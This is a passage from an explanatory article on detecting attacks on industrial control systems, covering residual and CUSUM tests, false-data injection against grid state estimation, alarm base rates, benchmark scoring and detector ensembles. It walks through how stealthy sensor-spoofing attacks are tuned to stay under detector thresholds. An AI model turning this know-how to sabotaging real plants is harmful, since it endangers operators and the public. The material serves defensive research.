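# Ensembles, cascades and attacker–defender training in the security of cyber-physical systems

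## Cyber-physical systems, attacks on them, and how detectors work

In a cyber-physical system, such as a water plant, power grid, factory or car, networked computers measure and control a physical process. An intruder who reaches these computers can copy or delete data, but can also make a tank overflow, destroy a motor or cut power to a district. Operators therefore use detectors, which are models or rules that read sensor values, commands or network traffic and raise an alarm when they detect signs of an attack. Many research systems now use several learned models instead of one, in the hope that one model catches what another misses.

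### A tank, a pump and a controller

A single water tank can explain most of the subject. Water enters through a valve, a pump removes it, and a sensor measures the level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensor and controls the valve and pump. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues experimented on a tank like this in a room-sized water treatment plant. The tank's low mark is 0.5 m and its high mark is 0.8 m. The PLC closes the valve when the water reaches the high mark, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m.

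An attacker can interfere with this loop at several points. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes these attacks by the mismatch each one creates. If the attacker sends false readings, the level reported to the PLC differs from the actual level in the tank. If the attacker sends false commands, the pump or valve does something other than what the PLC ordered. If the attacker has taken over the PLC itself, its orders no longer follow from its readings.

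An attacker can make the tank overflow with false readings alone. The attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the water, and the PLC keeps the valve open until the reported level reaches 0.8 m. If the real level is 0.3 m higher by then, the tank is full. Attackers can also use false commands. In the same plant, Urbina and colleagues made an acid-dosing pump ignore its "off" commands and report that it was off.

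An attacker can falsify sensor readings by recording them during normal operation and replaying them during the attack. Stuxnet, malware aimed at the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, reprogrammed PLCs and hid the changes from the operators, as Falliere, O Murchu and Chien reported in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Langner found that the malware looped 21 seconds of recorded sensor values while gas pressure rose in the centrifuges, though its later and better-known attack on rotor speed did not use replay.

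A strange reading can come from a fault as well as an attack. If the valve is open and the level does not rise, a part may have broken. Engineers have been developing methods for finding such faults for more than four decades, and attack detection borrows heavily from them. Unlike a fault, however, an attack may be designed to avoid detection.

### Predict, subtract, compare

The commonest kind of detector for physical data starts from a prediction. For the tank, the prediction follows from the conservation of water. If h is the level, A the area of the tank's base, and Q_in and Q_out the volumes that flow in and out during one second, then

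h(next second) = h(now) + (Q_in − Q_out) / A

The detector predicts the next level from the last reported level and the valve and pump commands. It subtracts this prediction from the reading that arrives to get the residual. In the simplest test, the detector raises an alarm whenever the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

An example with invented numbers shows where this falls short. Suppose the water rises 1 mm a second with the valve open and the pump off, and the attacker lets the reported level rise only 0.5 mm a second. The reported level takes ten minutes to rise from 0.5 m to 0.8 m, by which time the water is at 1.1 m. The residual each second is 0.5 mm. If ripples sometimes cause harmless residuals of 0.8 mm, the operator will have set the threshold at perhaps 1 mm, and no alarm sounds.

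A running sum does better, because the error always points the same way and never stops. The usual version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts at zero and changes at each step by the rule

S(next) = max(0, S(now) + |r| − δ)

where |r| is the size of the residual and δ is a small allowance, set a little above the residual's usual size so that the sum stays near zero on ordinary days. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold τ, and the sum then starts again from zero. With δ at 0.3 mm and τ at 5 mm, the attack above adds 0.2 mm to the sum every second. The alarm comes after about 25 seconds, when the real level is just over a centimetre above the reported one.

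An attacker who knows both numbers can still stay below the threshold, but after a small initial jump, the gap between the reported and actual levels can grow by no more than 0.3 mm a second. The reported level reaches 0.8 m after about seven minutes, when the water is at roughly 0.93 m, and nothing spills. Against the simple 1 mm test, the same attacker could hold the reported level almost still and flood the room.

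Urbina and colleagues found this pattern on real equipment. Both tests caught false readings from the plant's acidity sensor, but only the running sum caught the pump failing to follow its commands. On the tank, they ran 20 attacks designed to stay undetected. The simple test allowed a large spill unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent, while a running sum tuned to one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented overflow. They call that rate tolerable, but it means about eight false alarms a day from one tank, and a plant with a hundred such loops would need a far lower rate for each loop.

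Tuning is mostly empirical, although theoretical rules exist. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), on water networks, and *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) both set the allowance and the threshold from past residuals. The power-grid study also describes a version with a separate sum for each meter, which helps locate the problem.

Few processes are as simple as a tank, so the prediction often has to come from a model fitted to past data. An autoregressive model predicts a sensor's next reading from its last few readings, without using the commands. This makes it weak against replay, because a recording of normal operation is consistent with itself. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) tested a detector that combined an autoregressive model with CUSUM. Replayed readings cut its recall, the share of attacked time points that it flagged, to 0.0046, and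 a constant reading at the sensor's average cut it to zero. A model that also uses the commands might detect a replay, because a replayed level that rises while the valve is shut leaves a residual.

### When the checks agree on a false value

Installing a second level sensor is a partial remedy. If the two readings differ by more than a centimetre, something is wrong, but comparing them misses an attack that adds 5 cm to both, because their difference is still zero.

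The level equation would reveal a sudden jump of 5 cm, but not the same 5 cm introduced at 0.2 mm a second, which takes about four minutes and stays within the allowance of 0.3 mm. An attack of this sort passes both checks, so it is in their shared blind spot, the set of attacks that every detector in a system misses.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, gave the general form of the two-meter trick. A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from many meters at once, using the model

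z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings. The state x is the list of n quantities the control centre wants to know, such as the voltage angles at the nodes of the grid. H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, fixed by the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. Multiplying H by a state gives the readings that state would produce without measurement error, and e is that error. The control centre computes the best-fitting state, x̂, and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large overall.

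Now the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses it so that

a = Hc

where c is any list of n errors that the attacker would like to see in the estimate. Since Hc is exactly what the meters would show if the state had shifted by c, the best fit shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

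In the tank, x is a single number, the level, and H is a column of two ones because each sensor reads the level directly. If c is 5 cm, a adds 5 cm to each sensor's reading. If the attacker added 5 cm to only one reading, the estimate (the average) would move by 2.5 cm and each reading would differ from it by 2.5 cm, which a test can detect.

So the attack needs knowledge of H and control of the right meters. Liu and colleagues prove that any m − n + 1 meters are enough to produce some error in the estimate; for two sensors and one level, that means both sensors. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker controlling a random 30% of them could build such an attack about 60% of the time. An attacker who could choose the weakest spot needed four. The analysis uses a linear approximation of power flow, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both the knowledge and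 the access are hard to get. The argument still applies well beyond grids, because a consistency check cannot detect false values that are consistent, however many instruments it compares.

### Learning from attacks or from normal days

When a process has too many interacting parts to model with hand-written equations, researchers train detectors on recorded data. Some detectors learn from recordings in which someone has labelled the periods under attack. Others learn only from normal operation and treat any departure from it as suspect.

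Detectors trained on labelled attacks have high detection rates on similar attacks, but few plants have any labelled attacks. Wolsing, Kus and colleagues warn in *One IDS is not Enough!* that a detector trained this way may find only the attacks it was trained on, or slight variants of them. Plants do collect data from normal operation every day. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites the scarcity and cost of attack labels as a reason why detecting departures from normal became a major line of research.

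Such a detector can be very simple. One that Wolsing and colleagues use stores only the lowest and highest value of each sensor during training and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside that range. Much more complex detectors use autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained only on normal data reconstructs abnormal data poorly, so the detector uses the reconstruction error in place of the residual.

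A detector trained without examples of attacks raises false alarms. A new pump schedule or a worn valve also departs from the training data, and the detector has not learned to tell such changes from attacks.

### Why most alarms can be false

How much false alarms matter depends on how rare attacks are. Take a detector that judges the plant in short windows of time. It raises an alarm in 90% of the windows under attack and in 1% of the normal ones, and one window in 10,000 is under attack. Out of a million windows:

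| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. Ignoring how rare attacks are when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. With a new window every 10 seconds, there are 8,640 windows a day, so a 1% false alarm rate produces about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, which is less than one false alarm a day.

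Someone has to investigate each alarm and decide whether to interrupt the plant. Wolsing and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, in which operators begin to ignore the detector and miss a real attack. Urbina and colleagues argue for reporting the expected time between false alarms instead of a percentage, partly for this reason, since an operator learns more from "one an hour" than from "0.1%".

### Testbeds and scores

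Researchers rarely get to attack a working plant, so most results come from a handful of testbeds, which are real or simulated plants that can be attacked safely. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a real six-stage treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its data set covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, recorded from 51 sensors and actuators. Wolsing and colleagues count 36 attacks in it. WADI (Water Distribution), at the same university, can take treated water from SWaT and send it through tanks to simulated consumers. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the WADI data set as 14 normal days and two days with attacks, recorded from 127 sensors. The data set contains 14 attacks.

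BATADAL, which began as a competition between detection algorithms, is a water distribution network simulated with EPANET software. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant, published in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers and later used by security researchers.

Attacks are far more common in these data than in any real plant. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives the share of anomalous data as 12.1% for SWaT and 5.8% for WADI. At SWaT's share, about 93% of the alarms from the detector in the example above would be real, compared with 0.9% if one window in 10,000 contained an attack. A good benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms the operators of a real plant will face.

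Three scores recur in this literature. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Recall is the share of attacked time points or windows that raise an alarm, in other words the detection rate. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high.

Most papers compute these scores over single time points, which gives long attacks more weight. Suppose a recording contains one attack of 900 time points and nine attacks of 10 points each. A detector that finds only the long attack has a recall of 91% even though it misses nine of the ten attacks, while one that finds only the nine short attacks has a recall of 9%. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial detectors, found this effect on SWaT, where detectors did better on point-based scores than on scores that take time into account.

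"Point adjustment", a popular correction, made scoring worse by giving a detector that flags a single point of an attack credit for the whole attack. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the practice, arguing that operators care whether an attack was noticed, not how often the score crossed the threshold. That is a fair point, but a detector that flags points at random will hit most long attacks at least once and get full credit for each. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.96 on WADI while flagging 0.17% of the time points, and beat the best real detector in the study.

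Random detectors are less likely to score well under newer metrics, provided that researchers report their results honestly. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested random detectors under these metrics on six other benchmarks. A single random run seldom scored well under any of them, but under some, keeping the best of a few runs was enough. Under affiliation-F1, a popular metric, the best of three random runs came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings in the largest benchmark. Metrics based on precision and recall across all thresholds were much less vulnerable.

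All this makes published F1 values hard to compare. Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026), in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, tested five neural networks on SWaT, and the best reached 0.509. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI for its own method. Some of the gap on SWaT surely comes from the models, but the two studies also prepared and scored the data separately. Alongside their time-aware scores, Wolsing and colleagues report two counts that are easier to interpret, the number of attacks the detector found and the number of separate alarms that overlapped no attack.

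### Several models, and what the attacker knows

Designers who use more than one model can arrange them in parallel, in sequence or in opposition. In an ensemble, several detectors analyze the same data, and a combiner, such as a majority vote, merges their outputs into one decision. In a cascade, an earlier model selects which cases to pass to a later one, which usually needs more computation. In attacker–defender training, a learned attacker and a learned defender are trained against each other, usually in turns.

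How well each of these attacks works depends on what the attacker knows about the plant and, separately, about the detector. Replay requires no knowledge of either, only access to the sensor signals. An attack that cancels its own traces needs a good model of the plant, and *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) shows that errors in the attacker's model leave a residual. The attack may still go unnoticed if that residual is small compared with the noise.

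Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the detector. A black-box attacker knows nothing of its inner workings and can at most try inputs and watch for alarms. A grey-box attacker knows something, perhaps the type of model or the data behind it. That may be enough to train a substitute and build an attack against it, in the hope that the attack will transfer, or also work on the real detector. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector. Urbina and colleagues assume this worst case, in which the attacker knows the physical model, the test and the thresholds. Such an attacker is adaptive and will change the attack to stay under the threshold if the operator lowers it. The detection rate is then zero by construction, so they measure how much damage the attacker can do per minute without raising an alarm.

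An attacker's level of knowledge can change. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes extraction attacks, in which repeated queries reveal a model's parameters or decision boundaries, so a black box can become a grey one. It distinguishes these from evasion, which disguises the input to a trained model, and poisoning, which corrupts the training data. Poisoning is a particular worry for detectors that learn from recordings of normal operation, because they learn to accept an attack already present in those recordings as normal.

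An attacker facing several models has more to find out, such as how the combiner counts votes or which cases the first model of a cascade lets through. Defenders can't rely on this, though. Fooling both level sensors took no more knowledge than fooling one, because the same 5 cm worked on each.

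## Combining detectors in an ensemble

Suppose three detectors monitor the same tank and one raises an alarm. The combiner determines whether the operator is alerted, and the simplest combiners only count alarms. The "any" rule requires just one alarm, while the "all" rule requires every detector to raise an alarm at the same time. A k-of-n rule requires at least k alarms from n detectors, so a majority vote among three detectors is a two-of-three rule.

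### Votes, weights and stacking

A weighted vote covers all of these rules. Number the detectors from 1 to n, let v be 1 for a detector that raises an alarm and 0 for one that stays silent, and give each detector a weight w. The combiner raises an alarm if

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ ≥ t

where t is a threshold. When every weight is 1, setting t to 1 gives "any", setting it to n gives "all", and setting it to k gives k-of-n. Unequal weights let one reliable detector outvote two poor ones. A weight can also be negative, so that an alarm from that detector counts against an overall alarm. This can help if the detector tends to go off at the wrong times. Many detectors also produce a numerical score, and a combiner can average the scores and compare the average with a threshold.

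In stacking, the combiner is a model trained on the detectors' outputs. The simplest version is a lookup table. Eight detectors can produce 2⁸ = 256 patterns of alarm and silence, and the table records whether each pattern occurred more often during attacks or normal operation. Logistic regression fits a weighted sum to the same data. A small neural network can also fit combinations, such as an alarm from one detector that matters only while another is silent.

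Stacking needs labelled recordings of attacks, which few plants have. Designers also have to keep those recordings separate from the detectors' training data. A detector usually does better on data it was trained on, so a combiner fitted to those results would give that detector too much weight.

An ensemble can combine detectors of different types or many models of one type, as in a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees. Either way, combining them helps more when they make mistakes on different cases.

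### What independent errors are worth

Suppose three detectors each raise an alarm in 80% of the windows under attack and in 1% of the normal ones. Suppose also, for now, that their errors are independent, so a miss by one detector does not change the chance that another misses.

"Any" misses an attack only if all three detectors miss it. The chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the ensemble detects 99.2%. It stays silent in a normal window only if all three stay silent, so its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. "All" detects 0.8³, or 51.2%, with a false alarm rate of 0.01³, or 0.0001%. For two-of-three, add the chance that exactly two detectors raise an alarm to the chance that all three do:

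3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6%

For normal windows, replacing 0.8 with 0.01 and 0.2 with 0.99 in the same sum gives a false alarm rate of 0.03%.

A two-of-three vote therefore detects more attacks than a single detector and raises far fewer false alarms. If one window in 10,000 is under attack, about 23% of the vote's alarms are real, compared with 0.8% for a single detector.

Now suppose that 15% of attacks are invisible to all three detectors, like the false 5 cm that passed both checks on the tank. Each detector still detects 80% of attacks overall, so it must detect 80/85, or 94.1%, of the visible ones. The detectors' individual test results would stay the same, but the ensemble's would change considerably.

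| Rule | Detection, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Detection, 15% of attacks invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 1% | 80% |
| Any | 99.2% | 2.97% | 85.0% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% | 84.2% |
| All | 51.2% | 0.0001% | 70.9% |

The "any" rule now detects only five percentage points more attacks than a single detector, instead of 19. Adding more detectors of the same sort would not help, because ten would still detect 85% of attacks and would raise false alarms in 9.6% of normal windows.

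False alarms can overlap too. Suppose half of each detector's false alarms come from events that set off all three, such as a scheduled shutdown. The false alarm rate of two-of-three is then 0.51%, about half that of a single detector, compared with about a thirtieth when errors are independent.

The gain from an ensemble depends on how independent the detectors' errors are. Their individual scores do not show this, so it is necessary to run the detectors on the same attacks and compare which ones each detector misses.

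### Eight detectors on one water plant

Wolsing and colleagues made that comparison in 2023, with eight detectors trained only on normal operation. Four of the detectors are fairly complex. Invariant learns rules that always hold in normal data, for example that the inlet valve is open whenever the level rises. Seq2SeqNN predicts the plant's behaviour with neural networks, TABOR does so with timed automata, and PASAD isolates the regular part of a signal and looks for departures from it. The other four are simple checks. MinMax is the range check described earlier, Gradient checks for steep rises and falls, Steadytime checks for frozen values, and Histogram checks for unusual distributions of values.

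Of the 36 attacks on SWaT, 33 were found by at least one of the eight detectors. Invariant found the most, 30, but raised 217 false alarms, while Histogram found 13 and raised none. Detectors this different ought to be good candidates for an ensemble.

Their errors were still far from independent. Given the number of attacks each detector found, independent errors would have led all eight to miss a given attack about once in 1,900 attacks. The group would then almost certainly have found all 36, but it missed three. All eight would have flagged the same attack about once in 114 attacks, but they did so at the same moment in four of the 36.

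The table gives results for three of the detectors and for the combiners. The F1 score is a time-aware version, scaled from 0 to 100. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the result after a cleaning step explained below.

| | Attacks found, of 36 | Separate false alarms | Time-aware F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax alone | 23 → 24 | 9 → 1 | 55.6 → 52.0 |
| Invariant alone | 30 → 13 | 217 → 10 | 38.6 → 42.8 |
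| Gradient alone | 25 → 26 | 64 → 2 | 9.2 → 41.1 |
| Any | 33 → 32 | 160 → 40 | 26.4 → 26.6 |
| At least two | 30 → 29 | 68 → 15 | 41.6 → 46.2 |
| At least three | 26 → 25 | 60 → 7 | 44.9 → 51.1 |
| At least four | 17 → 16 | 34 → 6 | 48.5 → 48.9 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 5.6 → 7.4 |
| Optimised weights | 29 → 28 | 11 → 6 | 66.7 → 69.0 |

The "any" vote produced 160 false alarms in four days, or 40 a day. This is fewer than Invariant produced alone, because alarms that run together count as one. Stricter votes produced fewer false alarms, but the number of attacks they detected fell quickly. None of the simple votes reached the F1 of MinMax alone.

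Weighted voting did much better, with an F1 of 66.7 against 55.6 for MinMax. But the weights came from a search program that tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest F1 on SWaT's attacks, the same attacks used to test the ensemble. Wolsing and colleagues say that an operator could not run this search, for lack of attack data, and they present 66.7 as a measure of potential. The comparison with MinMax is uneven, because MinMax trained only on normal data.

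MinMax received a weight of 0.99, equal to the threshold, so it could set off the ensemble alone. Invariant received 0.88 despite its 217 false alarms. Gradient received −0.33 and PASAD −0.91, so an alarm from either made an overall alarm less likely. PASAD's alarms often came when there was no attack, and its negative weight apparently served to cancel other detectors' false alarms. An engineer who had not seen the attacks would probably not have chosen these weights.

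### Cleaning alarms over time

Timing is one problem with simple votes. One detector may flag an attack as it begins and another some minutes later, so a vote that only combines alarms raised at the same moment never counts the two together. Gradient, for instance, tends to flag the start and the end of an attack, and the second alarm often comes just after the attack has ended and so counts as false.

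Wolsing and colleagues therefore cleaned each detector's alarms before voting. They extended alarms from MinMax and Gradient by one minute, ignored alarms from Invariant that lasted ten seconds or less, and dropped alarms from TABOR that lasted a single time point. False alarms fell sharply, and a vote of at least three detectors now found 25 attacks with seven false alarms, close to the 28 attacks and six false alarms obtained with the optimised weights.

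However, much of the improvement came from the cleaning, which also changed the individual detectors, so the case for voting looks weaker than the study suggests. After cleaning, Gradient alone found 26 attacks with two false alarms, which is more attacks and fewer false alarms than when at least three votes were required. Requiring at least two votes found 29 attacks, three more than Gradient, but also raised 13 more false alarms. One set of hand-picked weights clearly beat Gradient, with 29 attacks and three false alarms, but Wolsing and colleagues found it while experimenting on the same data.

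Some of the cleaning's success also comes from how the study counts false alarms. An alarm is false only if it overlaps no attack. Lengthening alarms by a minute can join a late alarm to an earlier one that did overlap an attack, and the late one then no longer counts as false. The researchers also chose their four rules after looking at alarms on SWaT's attacks, so the rules benefit from some hindsight. Cleaning cut Invariant's detections from 30 attacks to 13, probably because many of the attacks it had "found" only coincided with one of its short random alarms.

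On WADI, the second water testbed, the detectors together found 13 of the 14 attacks. Optimised weights again improved F1 by about 12 points, to 70.0 from the best single detector's 58.1. A simple vote, which required at least two detectors to agree, found all 13 attacks with four false alarms, or two after cleaning. This was the best result for a simple vote in the study. The best single detector by this measure found nine attacks with seven false alarms. However, the vote's F1 was only 39.2 because its precision was low. Its alarms probably lasted much longer than the attacks, which the count of false alarms does not penalise.

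### Reusing a combiner in another plant

An operator who lacks attack recordings might use those from another plant. Wolsing and colleagues trained combiners on attacks from one testbed and used them on the other, retraining only the eight detectors on the second testbed's normal data. This works if each detector behaves similarly in both places, so that an alarm from MinMax, for example, is about as strong a sign of an attack in one plant as in the other.

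A small neural network did best in both directions. Trained on SWaT and used on WADI, it reached an F1 of 70.9, just below the 72.5 reached by weights optimised on WADI itself, and found 11 attacks with three false alarms. Trained on WADI and used on SWaT, it reached 64.1 and found 27 attacks, but raised 18 false alarms, compared with seven for the simple vote of at least three detectors. Weights optimised on WADI scored only 46.6 on SWaT, below MinMax alone, which supports the suspicion that such weights fit the particular attacks in a recording.

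Training on SWaT may have given better results because it contains more attacks. Wolsing and colleagues tested this by training on only its first 14 attacks, the number in WADI, and the results changed by about one point on average. The more serious limit is that both testbeds are water systems at the same university, so it is unknown whether a combiner trained there would work in a refinery or a substation.

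### Gains of a point or two

Ensembles of detectors trained on labelled attacks have usually gained far less. Wolsing and colleagues list several from earlier work, with improvements of 0.14 points, 0.41 points, "below 1%" and, at best, 1.62 points of accuracy. One reason is that there was little room to improve. The ensemble that gained 0.14 points started from a single model with an F1 of 99.58%, so even a perfect combiner could have added only 0.42 points. Another likely reason is that models trained on the same labelled attacks learn to recognise the same ones.

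An ensemble can also make detection worse. *Hybrid Ensemble Method for Detecting Cyber-Attacks in Water Distribution Systems* (Ahmed, 2025) stacked three models on the BATADAL data, using logistic regression to combine them. The models were a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences). Ahmed reports that the full stack performed best, but the paper's results table does not match this claim.

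| | Precision | Recall | F1 for attacks | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.608 | 0.602 | 0.605 | 0.955 |
| XGBoost | 0.912 | 0.633 | 0.747 | 0.968 |
| LSTM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.446 |
| XGBoost and random forest | 0.921 | 0.592 | 0.7205 | 0.972 |
| All three | 0.921 | 0.592 | 0.7205 | 0.972 |

XGBoost alone has the highest F1. Of the 98 hours under attack in the test data, it found 62 with six false alarms, while the stack found 58 with five. The stack thus lost four hours of attack to avoid one false alarm. AUC, the chance that a random attack hour gets a higher score than a random normal hour, did rise slightly, so the stack ranks the hours a little better and might do better with another threshold. (The abstract gives its AUC as 0.9826, but that is the accuracy in the results table.)

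The LSTM never detected an attack, and its AUC was worse than guessing. Adding it to the other two models changed none of the reported figures. Ahmed still credits it with a "modest yet consistent improvement in recall" and with protection against slow attacks. The results do not support this, because adding the LSTM to either XGBoost or the random forest alone lowered recall. Every model's scores may be somewhat inflated, because Ahmed split the recordings into training and test hours in a way that can put neighbouring hours of the same attack in both sets.

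*RHAD* (2025) describes a more elaborate combiner that changes while it runs. Its five detectors are a random forest, a support vector machine and three neural networks. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) adjusts their weights and can replace the detector with the lowest recent confidence. The vote covers each detector's last ten outputs and gives older ones less weight. An output five steps old has about 22% of the weight of a new one.

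The scheduler's rewards depend partly on data labelled as attack or non-attack, so this is another method for places with attack data. On recordings from a simulated SCADA network, the kind of system that supervises remote equipment, RHAD reached 99.19% accuracy against 98.35% for the best single model, and an F1 of 0.989 against 0.987. On recordings from a water distribution testbed, its accuracy was 98.35% against 96.33%. RHAD was the slowest system in both tests, taking 573 seconds on the SCADA data compared with 519 for the best single model and 242 for the random forest.

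### Another copy or another kind of evidence

The most useful part of *RHAD* is a series of tests in which its designers removed one component at a time. Replacing the learned scheduler with a random choice of detectors lowered F1 by 2.12 points on the water data. Giving all the detectors the same architecture lowered it more than any other change. In a further test, the designers removed components cumulatively. Once all the detectors were of one type, choosing among them carefully helped little. Removing the scheduler lowered F1 only from 93.18% to 92.53%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

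Tyagi's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Arkansas, *Graph-Based and Ensemble Anomaly Detection for Smart Water Treatment Systems*, also found gains from combining detectors. It builds on a graph deviation network, a model that learns which sensors depend on each other and flags readings that do not fit. The original detector uses only prediction errors. Tyagi added reconstruction errors, and the number of attack segments detected on SWaT rose from 12 to 18 of 35. Combining the five best variants of the network then raised F1 from 0.835 to 0.854.

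Those two F1 values are "oracle" scores, meaning that the attack labels were used to choose the fixed threshold with the highest F1. An operator who has to set the threshold in advance should expect lower scores from both the single model and the ensemble. Tyagi also replaced the fixed threshold with a small learned model and reached an F1 of 0.920. This is above the oracle score, which is a limit only for fixed thresholds. But the learned model needs calibration in what Tyagi calls a semi-supervised setting, so it does not solve the problem of missing labels either. The new signal and the new decision rule each seem to have mattered more than the extra copies.

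Detectors can differ most when they use different data. *Poster* (2026), a conference poster, gives the example of an attacker who floods the network with messages. A detector that monitors message timing should catch this easily, but one that monitors the physical process may not. The poster proposes that operators share news of current attacks and switch to a detector suited to those attacks, instead of running a fixed ensemble. This could reduce false alarms, but it depends on the next attack resembling current ones.

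In *Deep Defence on Wheels*, Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026) run two such detectors side by side on one chip for cars. A car's control units communicate over a shared network called CAN, on which any unit can send messages and none can check who sent them. Each message has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. The first detector, trained on labelled attacks, reads the identifier and data of every message. The second, an autoencoder trained on normal traffic, reads only the identifiers, in blocks of 100 messages. The combiner is "any", so an alarm from either detector is enough, but the system reports an alarm from the autoencoder alone as an unclassified anomaly.

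Each detector did well on its own. The supervised one misclassified 11 of 620,200 messages in one data set. On recordings from a Hyundai Sonata, the autoencoder flagged 94% to 99.5% of the blocks under attack, depending on the type of attack, although its training data contained no attacks. But Khandelwal and Shreejith tested the two separately, so their results don't show how many more attacks the pair would detect than either one alone, or how many false alarms the pair would raise.

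False alarms could be a problem, because the "any" rule passes on every false alarm from either detector. On a Chevrolet Spark, the autoencoder wrongly flagged 27 of 1,504 normal blocks, or 1.8%. Khandelwal and Shreejith give 2,000 messages a second as realistic for a fast CAN network. At that speed, a car produces 20 blocks a second, which would mean a false alarm roughly every three seconds. The false alarm rate may be lower in ordinary driving, since these blocks came from recordings made during attack experiments. On the Sonata, there were no false alarms in 1,785 normal blocks, but that is only a minute and a half of traffic at 2,000 messages a second.

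Although each detector covers some of the other's gaps, Khandelwal and Shreejith acknowledge that both may miss a new type of attack that changes the data in messages but leaves the usual sequence of identifiers. The autoencoder has no anomaly to detect, and the supervised model was not trained on anything similar.

*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) raises a related objection to running specialised detectors in parallel. A message may look normal to a network detector and a tank level may look normal to a process detector, even though the two are inconsistent. The paper also considers it unclear how to merge the detectors' alarms sensibly, and argues for a single model of network and process together. Such a model could check one against the other, but there would be no second detector to help when it is wrong.

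### When detectors are wrong together

Detectors with different designs can still make similar errors. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to the residuals of five detectors on SWaT. It set each detector's threshold at the level that 1% of its normal training data exceeded, so the expected false alarm rate was about 1%. Four of the detectors, all neural networks or close relatives with quite different designs, had false alarm rates between 78.3% and 80.3% on normal test data. The fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal operation, had a rate of 1.3%.

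A vote among all five detectors could not have corrected the errors of these four. Even if their errors overlapped as little as possible, at least three of them would have been wrong together more than half of the time, and three votes are a majority. The errors probably arose because the plant's normal behaviour changed between the training and test recordings, though Shi and colleagues did not trace what changed physically. Recalibrating one of the four with a threshold that followed recent data reduced its false alarm rate to 3.3%, and the detector still flagged 71.1% of the attacked time points.

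Natural events can have the same effect. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran 29 detectors on 25 years of hourly data from a French nuclear site, where leaves carried by the rivers sometimes clog the cooling-water filters. The data contain no attacks, but the detection problem is similar. Most detectors found the two obvious clusters of clogging events, but few found the isolated events. Many also raised the same false alarms, two of which coincided with scheduled shutdowns of a reactor.

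The simple average of all 29 detectors' scores ranked among the top six methods. This helps an operator who has no labelled events and so cannot tell which detector is best. Averaging only the best few detectors did better, and in one case beat the best single detector, but choosing those few required labelled events.

An ensemble can also tolerate hardware faults better than a single detector, a benefit that detection scores do not capture. *Silent Blindness* (2026) examines faults in malware-detection circuits inside a computer chip. In a single neural network, 22.6% of the possible faults were critical, and the worst reduced recall to zero. With ten networks and equal votes, no single fault was critical, and recall never fell below 63.6%. According to a companion study, ten detectors need ten times the silicon of one and add only one to six points of detection performance.

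In SWaT's optimised ensemble, MinMax could raise an alarm alone, so a fault that left MinMax's alarm permanently on would have kept the ensemble's alarm on too, unless a negative vote happened to cancel it. Making the votes more equal would let the ensemble tolerate such a fault but would somewhat lower its F1. This only protects against a fault in one member, and an attacker can try to deceive several at once.

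## Whether an ensemble resists an attacker who adapts to it

The results so far come from recorded attacks, which were fixed before anyone built the ensemble. An adaptive attacker can study the ensemble first and then choose an attack that it misses. The usual argument that an ensemble helps here too runs roughly as follows:

1. To stay undetected, the attacker has to fool several models instead of one.
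2. Different models fail on different inputs, so an input that fools one will probably not fool the others.
3. Evading the ensemble therefore costs much more than evading any single member.

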